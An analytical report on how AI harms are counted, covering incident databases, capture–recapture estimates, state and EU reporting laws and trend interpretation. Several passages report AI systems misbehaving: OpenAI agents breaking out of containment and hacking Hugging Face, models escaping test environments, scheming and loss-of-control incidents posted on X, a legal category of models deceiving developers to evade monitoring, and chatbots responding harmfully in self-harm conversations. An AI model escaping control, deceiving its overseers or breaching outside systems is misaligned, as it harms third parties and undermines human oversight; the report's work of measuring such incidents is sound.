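The best comparison for AI involves self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's records from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54% of the months, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports in a month.

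The AIID's count also tracked the rise and fall in collisions poorly. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to no more than 0.20. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the AIID's count rose slightly over the following months. Abraham and colleagues attribute that rise to a surge in media coverage.

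These figures don't show what percentage of collisions the AIID recorded, because Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals without matching individual collisions, and the AIID's series includes a few incidents from outside California. The state's list presumably also contains minor collisions in which the software did nothing wrong. If the AIID had left out only minor collisions, it would still be useful for studying serious crashes, but the comparison doesn't show how many serious crashes it missed. Even mandatory lists can have gaps, because companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out about the federal reporting system.

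The gap looks far larger for chatbots and self-harm, but the evidence is weaker. Mengesha and colleagues reached their estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 in three steps:

1. They estimated how many Americans used a chatbot each week. Their figure for December 2025 was about 243 million.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm in a given week. This came from OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
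3. They multiplied by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. From OpenAI's published tests, they put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

The estimate uses the ChatGPT figures for every other chatbot, although its competitors may be better or worse. More importantly, it counts bad responses, not injuries. If one in 10,000 of these conversations contributed to an injury, there were about 400 injuries, and the six individual cases in the AIID are a small fraction of them. If the rate was one in a million, there were about four, and the AIID may have missed none. Nobody knows the real rate, so the estimate can't show how many injuries the databases missed.

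Manufacturers must report serious problems with their medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which should make AI incidents in medicine easier to study. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI by August 2024, but it is unclear how well the agency's database of reports captures the problems specific to them.

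The relevant reports are hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that the standard names for medical devices include no codes for AI, so the researchers had to screen reports by hand. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers searched by manufacturer and product name, and the category they used for software problems covers ordinary programs as well as AI. Reporting is also optional for doctors and patients, so if a doctor notices that an AI tool has misread a scan and corrects it, there may be no report.

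For fraud, the data are too poor for even a rough estimate. Abraham and colleagues note that no regulator counts deepfake incidents relative to how widely people use the tools. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether harm from deepfake scams was rising and concluded that they couldn't tell from the available data. Scammers don't publish their attempts, and people who see through a fake call have little reason to report it.

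### Why two AI databases don't count as two lists

Researchers could try to apply capture–recapture to the AIID and the OECD's monitor, and Allmendinger and colleagues have already done some of the matching. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the monitor, merged the duplicates they found and were left with 9,001 incidents. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor, so the other two databases miss many incidents that reach the news.

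But the two databases would probably give a total much too low, because both depend mainly on news articles. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen and journalists cover 100. Each database records 60 of those 100, chosen at random, so about 36 are in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which is the number of incidents in the news but leaves out the 900 that no journalist covered.

Errors in the databases can instead raise the estimate. If the OECD's software also created 24 duplicates that researchers failed to spot, its list would grow to 84 and the estimate to 140. This error would bring the estimate closer to the true total, but the estimate would still leave out most of the incidents.

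The self-harm cases from 2025 show how little the method could add. Mengesha and colleagues found six in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor, but they don't say how many appear in both. The formula gives a total of six if all three of the OECD's cases are also in the AIID, and 18 if only one is. Either way, the result would mostly reflect which cases journalists had covered.

### Lists that would work

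A useful second list would have to come from sources other than the press. Ezell and colleagues point out that the companies that develop and deploy AI systems can collect far more complete data about incidents than public databases can. For self-harm, researchers could compare the conversations a chatbot company flagged with coroners' files and hospital records. For self-driving cars, they could use companies' collision reports, insurance claims and hospital admissions. For scams, they could compare banks' reimbursement records with complaints to the police.

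None of these lists would be fully independent, because a fatal crash would probably appear on all of them and a sprained wrist might appear on none. Researchers could reduce the problem by estimating severe and minor injuries separately, much as Meurs and colleagues did for companies of different sizes. They would also need the same definition of an incident on every list and enough personal information to match the cases. Meurs and colleagues could match companies by name, but matching people who had died by suicide would require much stricter privacy protections.

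Capture–recapture also can't count harms that have no chance of reaching any list. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms too private or diffuse for incident reports. A survey wouldn't reveal the biased credit-scoring model, because the applicants don't know why the lender rejected them. An auditor could find the bias by comparing decisions about similar applicants from different postcodes, but only if someone suspected a problem and the lender shared its records.

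## Will reporting laws make the record more reliable?

Mandatory reporting could replace some of this guesswork, because companies that run AI systems hold records that journalists and database editors never see. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Officials will probably learn more about a few extreme events as a result, but the laws will do much less for the public record, because the American ones cover very few harms and none of the published rules guarantees that outsiders will see individual reports.

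### Who must report, and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of companies work at that scale. New York's RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), takes effect a year later and gives developers less time to report. Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats give its deadlines and the agencies that receive the reports.

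| Law | Who must report | To whom | Normal deadline | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after having reason to believe an incident happened | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | January 2027 |
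| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the organisations that use them | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |

In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

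The EU's high-risk category includes AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, so Article 73 could cover many more companies than the American laws. But the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Few reports under Article 73 are likely before the duties take effect.

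### What the thresholds leave out

SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
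- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York's definitions are the same.

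Hardly any of the well-known AI incidents would have to be reported under SB 53. The Arup fraud cost about a fortieth of the law's billion-dollar threshold, and people ran it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people, and the law's threshold is more than 50. The strike on the school in Minab killed far more than 50, but people approved it, and the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Adam Raine's death would count only if a chatbot's harmful answers amounted to "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. The theft of a leading model's weights wouldn't have to be reported either if nobody got hurt.

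The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, counts any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health. A suicide linked to a widely used chatbot could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

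The first prominent test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below the reporting threshold. Breaking into another company's systems isn't on the law's list of reportable incidents unless it leads to one of the extreme outcomes. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

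California's attorney general used other powers instead. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported a demand for evidence, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported a lawsuit in November alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. A subpoena and a lawsuit could bring out far more evidence than a report under SB 53 would have, but officials can use them only for incidents they already know about.

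The reporting threshold may change. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing, and referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Until the legislature acts, developers will probably still not have to report most such escapes.

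### What the public will see

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The California legislature reasoned that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a fair concern when a report describes a weakness that nobody has fixed, but the exemption has no end date, so it also covers reports of weaknesses that companies fixed years ago.

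The public will get summaries rather than the reports themselves. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first summary is due in 2028. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and, as of August 2026, listed nothing as filed. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page where companies and members of the public submit reports, gives no count either, so there is no official figure for how many reports SB 53 has produced.

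Even a summary published promptly would be hard to use. If it showed that developers had reported three incidents in 2026, an AIID editor couldn't tell whether the three were already in the database, and so couldn't use the summary to correct or add a record. Researchers couldn't match the three with other lists for capture–recapture either. A summary that reported no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that nobody noticed, or that everything fell below the threshold.

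The EU's law doesn't guarantee more openness. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, which don't have to combine them or publish them.

### What American companies disclosed about cyberattacks

Older reporting requirements give some idea of what to expect. *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting* (Hajizada and Moore, 2023) compared three sources on cyberattacks from 2017 to 2022 against companies listed on American stock exchanges: the annual reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), notices of patient data breaches from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and media-reported attacks collected by Hackmageddon, a volunteer project.

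| Attacks found in | Number | Also found in | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings of 1,300 randomly chosen companies | 20 | Hackmageddon | 5 (25%) |
| Hackmageddon, all listed companies | 110 | SEC filings | 46 (42%) |
| HHS notices, listed companies | 15 | SEC filings | 6 (40%) |
| HHS notices, listed companies | 15 | Hackmageddon | 3 (20%) |

The media missed most of the attacks that companies disclosed, and companies left out more than half of the attacks that the media reported. Hajizada and Moore also give the number of attacks in the SEC sample as 18, which would raise the share of disclosed attacks that the media reported to 28%. From this sample, they estimate that all 7,809 companies whose filings mentioned "cyber" disclosed about 120 attacks in total, of which about 90 never appeared in Hackmageddon.

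The sample also allows a rough estimate of how many attacks both sources missed. Across the 1,300 companies, the filings disclosed 20 attacks and Hackmageddon recorded 11, five of which were also in the filings. The two-list formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 11 ÷ 5 = 44 attacks. The two sources together contain 26, so about 18 appeared in neither. An overlap of five is too small for a precise estimate, and the true total may be higher, since a company is presumably more likely to disclose an attack that is already in the news.

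These gaps don't prove that companies broke the rules. During those years the SEC only issued guidance, which asked companies to disclose "material" attacks, as judged by the same reasonable-investor test that applies to AI incidents. The SEC adopted stronger rules in 2023, after the period Hajizada and Moore studied.

The health notices did better, as the HHS list included every breach of patient data that Hajizada and Moore found in the SEC filings or in Hackmageddon. There were only 15 such breaches, so this is weak evidence, and the comparison can't reveal breaches that all three sources missed. A plausible explanation is that the duty to notify HHS has a clear trigger. A company can usually establish whether someone exposed patient records, but under the SEC's rule it has to judge whether an attack is material. SB 53 also requires judgement, because a developer has to decide whether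 a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Reporting laws also produce no reports from organisations they don't cover. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, started with 946 ransomware incidents from 2018 to 2021. After they removed duplicates, private companies, non-profits and foreign firms, they had only 61 companies that had to file annual reports with the SEC.

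The filings can be uninformative. Adams and Moore describe earlier research on boilerplate, generic text that lawyers and managers screen carefully and companies repeat every year. Some studies found that cybersecurity disclosures became less useful for predicting attacks after the SEC issued its first guidance in 2011, although others found that investors still learned from them. AI developers could also file boilerplate under SB 53, because the law asks only for a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

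### What carmakers reported about crashes

The closest precedent for AI is an order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021. It requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance. Unlike the state AI laws, it leads to public data on individual crashes, which outsiders can compare with other evidence. However, companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information, and many entries lack a description of what happened as a result.

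Some mandatory reports have been incomplete. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The duty to report gave the authorities a written statement to check and a way to punish the omission, but they could tell the account was incomplete because there was video of the crash.

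In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had filed many crash reports months after the crashes, although NHTSA's order required them within days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The order can also make careful companies look dangerous. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022. It had many cars with these systems on the road, and they sent it crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers had to wait for a customer to complain before they learned of a crash.

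### What a duty to report adds

Under a reporting law, officials can identify who should be reporting. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to register with the state, name three contacts and renew the registration every two years. If a registered developer reports nothing for years, officials know whom to ask. The editors of a news-based database have no such list, so when a company doesn't appear in their records, they can't easily tell whether it had no incidents or didn't disclose them.

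A common form makes reports easier to compare. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. That information is enough to avoid most duplicates but not to establish a cause. The form doesn't include the logs and technical details that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have.

Penalties give companies a reason to be truthful. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can demand up to $3 million for later violations. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but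 the penalty clauses don't apply to them.

Reports filed under these laws have not necessarily been verified. California's Office of Emergency Services must "review" what developers submit, but SB 53 doesn't require it to examine logs or contact victims. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could usefully test whether a developer's procedures for catching and reporting incidents work, but that isn't the same as investigating each incident.

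A legal duty to report also doesn't help when nobody detects an incident. In California the deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. New York's deadline can begin once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an internal inquiry unfinished, but someone still has to notice the first signs of an incident.

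Short deadlines can also reduce accuracy. A company will often know little after 72 hours, and both laws allow it to correct its report later but don't require it to. An early mistake could therefore remain in the state's files even after the company learns the truth. SB 53's whistleblower rules are a partial check, because they protect employees responsible for managing these risks who tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger.

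### The debate over mandatory reporting

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, argues for combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, they and others could report further ones voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. CSET says each kind has gaps when used alone. In American healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting left some incidents unrecorded and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as safety boards do in transport.

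This proposal is stronger than any of the American laws because it covers verification as well as disclosure. Comparing reports from several channels would also show how much each one misses, as long as somebody could match the cases. California already accepts reports from both developers and the public, and it uses the same definition of a critical safety incident for both. But it has to review the developers' reports and not the public's.

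Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might "not produce information that's all that useful". The OECD's monitor, which includes many forecasts and rumours, shows that a large collection can contain a lot of useless material. But Thierer's objection is weak against the current state laws, which require four pieces of information from a few very large companies. It would be stronger if every business that uses a chatbot had to report its mistakes.

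Thierer prefers a narrower duty that covers critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national database, takes a fairly similar position. It told Bloomberg Government that it would make reporting mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats from weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. The main question is therefore which incidents developers must report, and the Hugging Face case suggests that California's threshold is too high. A rule requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would have covered that incident and still been narrow.

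Thierer also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, thinks this fear already keeps companies from documenting harm. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would want a detailed, honest account of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The Future Society replies that records reduce the legal risk, because a company can use them to show that it learned from incidents and acted reasonably. Both can be right, because whether a record helps or hurts a company depends on whether it fixed the problem once it knew.

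McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would add nothing to the public record. It could weaken the record if it kept evidence out of court, since lawsuits have produced some of the most detailed public accounts of harm from chatbots.

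McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing information about software flaws and companies are less likely to resist. This is probably the easiest way to get a law passed, and it would cover events like the Hugging Face hack. But it would leave out biased loan decisions and chatbots that encourage self-harm, at least at first.

McGregor wants AI incident reporting to be "blameless," as in aviation, where people admit mistakes because the purpose is to prevent the next one. Fines for failing to report don't necessarily conflict with this, because a law can punish a company for hiding an incident without punishing it for the incident itself. To keep reporting blameless, though, the law would also need to limit how plaintiffs can use the reports. The exemptions in California and New York apply to public-records requests, not to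 evidence that a court orders a company to produce.

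## Do rising incident counts mean that AI is doing more harm?

Until better official data exist, most claims about trends in AI harm will rest on counts of news-based records. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is the source of the most widely quoted claim of 2026, that AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The count can't establish that AI did more harm in 2025, though it may well have, because the count also rises when journalists pay more attention or editors search harder. Even a real increase in harm may only mean that more people are using AI.

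### From 233 to 362

Both figures come from the AIID, and each record counts as one incident, however serious. A system's misreading of graduates' names at a ceremony in Arizona adds as much to the total as a chatbot's alleged role in planning a mass shooting.

The yearly totals apparently count incidents by the year they happened, so the totals for past years keep growing as editors add older cases. Stanford HAI says this in a footnote, and Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, repeats the warning. Of the 148 records that Atherton listed for May to July 2026, at least 37 describe events from 2025. That is about a tenth of the published total for 2025. Six of the 37 came from the search of Kosovo's local news. Atherton had also spent part of the previous three months searching other Balkan media for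 missed incidents.

The 2025 edition of the AI Index had already reported 233 incidents for 2024, according to RockCyber, a consultancy. The new edition therefore seems to compare the first counts for 2024 and 2025. That is fairer than comparing a first count for 2025 with a 2024 total that editors had spent an extra year adding to, but only if the editors searched equally hard both times.

Stanford HAI finds the same trend in the OECD's monitor, which recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and had a six-month average of 326 a month. But both databases depend on news, so a surge in coverage would raise both counts. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton says that increased media scrutiny explains part of the rise. Others who repeat the figures tend to leave out that explanation. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, for example,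 attributes the increase to the "broader presence of these systems in real-world settings".

The AI Index includes a survey of organisations, which does not rely on news reports. The share that reported any AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These answers still depend on what the organisations noticed and were willing to admit.

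### What a count is made of

Any incident count can be written as:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability that a harm is recorded + false and duplicate entries*

Exposure is the amount of use or contact that could lead to the harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The table starts with a year in which a database records 12 incidents, then shows three ways the count could double. All the numbers are invented.

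| | Year 1 | Year 2: more use | Year 2: more attention | Year 2: more dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| Total harms | 100 | 150 | 80 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Genuine records | 10 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| False and duplicate entries | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Recorded incidents** | **12** | **24** | **24** | **24** |

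In the second column of figures, each use is half as harmful as before, but use has tripled, so total harm rises by 50%. In the third, total harm falls by a fifth. AI has become more dangerous to use only in the last column. Someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell these cases apart.

### Counting the discussion as well as the incidents

Some researchers have tried to separate a real rise in incidents from a rise in reporting. *Scheming in the wild* found 65 incidents on X between 12 October and 12 November 2025, and 4.9 times as many (319) between 9 February and 12 March 2026. Over the same period, posts that seemed to discuss scheming rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. More discussion alone therefore probably doesn't explain the increase in incidents.

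This is a useful check, but it doesn't cover the other terms in the formula. The study didn't measure how many people used AI agents, so the rate per user could have gone up or down. Posts also had to include convincing evidence, usually a screenshot, so the count would rise if users got better at documenting what they saw. About three-quarters of the 698 incidents in the study only just reached the minimum score for inclusion.

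The size of an increase also depends on the starting month. In August 2026 the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the same organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, announced more than 300 incidents for July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that this was almost double the June figure. But the earlier study had already found 319 in 32 days. Unless the method changed in between, July was roughly level with late winter, and the doubling came mostly from a low June count. The observatory cautioned that it covers only what people post on X, and Eastern Eye (2026) noted that software developers had posted most of the cases.

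The OECD's software then recorded the announcement itself as an incident, so a news story about one rising count added to another. The entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026), is a composite narrative. The software's justification for the label was that the harms were "direct and significant", although the observatory had said most of the incidents caused no significant harm.

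A month later, the blogger and AI critic Gary Marcus announced a much larger jump. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's figure of "dozens" of incidents, given a few days earlier, with an Axios report of tens of thousands across more than one company. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies. AI agents can't have become hundreds of times more dangerous within days, so presumably people had just learned of more incidents.

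### A narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. An analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. "Among self-driving cars on American public roads, how many crashes with injury or property damage occur per million miles each year?" specifies all four, while "Is AI getting more dangerous?" specifies none.

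The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user figures.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

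The two trends lead to one of four labels, or to "unclassifiable" if the analyst can't establish either of them.

| Label | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising |
| Receding | Falling | Falling |

"Mitigating" is a poor term for a situation in which total harm can still be growing. The researchers warn readers to look at the underlying estimates as well.

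### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

In their main example, they estimate that chatbots encouraged American users, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. They reached this figure by multiplying the number of chatbot users by OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT.

The number of users is itself an estimate. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and about 18% of them were American. Dividing the number of American users by ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI websites, which fell from about 75% to 60%, gives an estimate of 34 million weekly American users for all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

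| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Share with a bad response (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues give the last figure as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the fraction is upside down. The correct fraction, 1.7/3, is about 0.57, and the rounded totals in the table give 0.56. All three values mean that a conversation in 2025 was a little over half as likely to go badly as one in 2024, while the number that went badly rose by two-thirds.

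The calculation provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. Dividing harm by exposure therefore returns that same share, and the fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's own test results, averaged over the year.

Yearly totals also don't show the fall in harm during 2025. Using the same inputs and assuming steady growth in users gives an estimate of about 650,000 bad conversations in July 2025, before OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model, and about 130,000 in December. The December figure is close to the one for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. If the inputs are right, total harm was far lower at the end of 2025 than in the middle, even though it rose from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses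 within a period.

Several assumptions carry the result:

- **ChatGPT's figures hold for every chatbot.** This is the biggest gap, because rivals' share was growing and Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini. Suppose that rivals had a third of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly 60% of the time. The overall share would then be about 42%, not 33%. That is still an improvement on 60%, so this assumption affects the size of the fall more than its direction, unless rivals were much better than ChatGPT in 2024 and then got worse.
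- **The tests match real conversations.** OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations, but models can behave worse as a conversation grows longer, and some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Some users may also have kept choosing older models.
- **The share of users who talk to chatbots about suicide didn't change.** OpenAI published its figure of 0.15% a week once, in October 2025. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew by more than three times.
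- **All conversations are equally serious.** Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers, who are also drawn to companion chatbots designed to agree with them. Harm to that group could have worsened while the average improved.

The researchers also tried to quantify their uncertainty by allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drawing thousands of random combinations. The result was 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

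Harm per conversation falls clearly in about 82% of the random combinations and rises clearly in about 14%. As a deliberate precaution, the model subtracts the second figure from the first and treats only the difference, a little under 70%, as classifiable. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. It also depends on rough guesses about the error. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the weight on "mitigating" would drop to about 39%. The model also draws harm and exposure independently, although here the researchers calculated one from the other.

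### Crashes, cyberattacks and scams

Self-driving cars are a much better case for the method, because American companies must report crashes. The number of reported crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, but the rate still fell unless that estimate is more than 70% too high. The model assigned a 91% probability to "mitigating".

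The researchers couldn't classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms because they couldn't establish the trend in either successful attacks or exposure. In annual data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most records didn't include the firm's size, and the organisations that contribute data change from year to year. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use it. That assumption makes the question one about cyberattacks in general. To measure exposure, they needed the number of attempted attacks, including failures, which attackers don't publish.

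Harm from deepfake investment scams was probably rising. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI had not reported on AI separately before, so there was no earlier number to compare. Old surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation. The researchers' only evidence on exposure was security companies' claims, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake attempts at call centres, which don't measure how many Americans saw a fake investment advert. They suspected that exposure was growing faster than harm, but did not classify it because that would have been a guess.

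Abstaining was right in both cases. The abstentions also show that the method can classify trends in accidents more easily than trends in crimes, because ordinary use leaves records while criminals hide their failed attempts. A dashboard of classified trends would therefore contain many more accidents than crimes.

### When reporting biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals, because stable biases cancel when one compares two periods. This works if a database records the same share of harms in both periods. For example, if it records 10% of harms each year and harms rise from 100 to 150, its count rises from 10 to 15, which correctly shows a 50% increase even though the database misses 90% of the harms.

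False entries don't cancel in the same way, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it. With 10 false entries in each year, the count would go from 20 to 25, an apparent rise of only 25%. A burst of false entries can reverse a trend, as 0APT's invented victims did for ransomware. Duplicates can inflate a trend, as in the OECD's 77 self-harm matches, which covered only three cases.

A change in the mix of harms can also make a trend misleading, even if every bias stays constant. Suppose a database always records half of all robotaxi crashes and 1% of all scams. In the first year there are 100 crashes and 1,000 scams, and it records 60 incidents. In the second year there are 200 crashes and 500 scams, and it records 105. The count has risen by 75%, while the number of harms has fallen by more than a third. The mix does change in practice. Booth reports that AIID records of AI-generated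 misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Separate monitoring questions for each kind of harm largely avoid this problem, which is a strong argument for the framework.

Most importantly, the probability that a harm is recorded changes over time. After Cruise suspended its robotaxis in 2023, its collisions almost stopped, but press interest pushed the AIID's count up. Databases also change their methods. The OECD has used its current classification method only since November 2024, so until it finishes relabelling older entries, a chart that crosses that date mixes entries classified by two different methods. The AIID's count may fall under its October 2026 guide, which sets a presumption against including failures that happen only in tests.

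OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) handles one of these problems by tracking each theme's share of coverage instead of the total amount. If journalists write twice as much about every kind of AI harm, the shares stay the same. But a theme's share can shrink while the harm itself grows, because coverage of another theme is growing faster.

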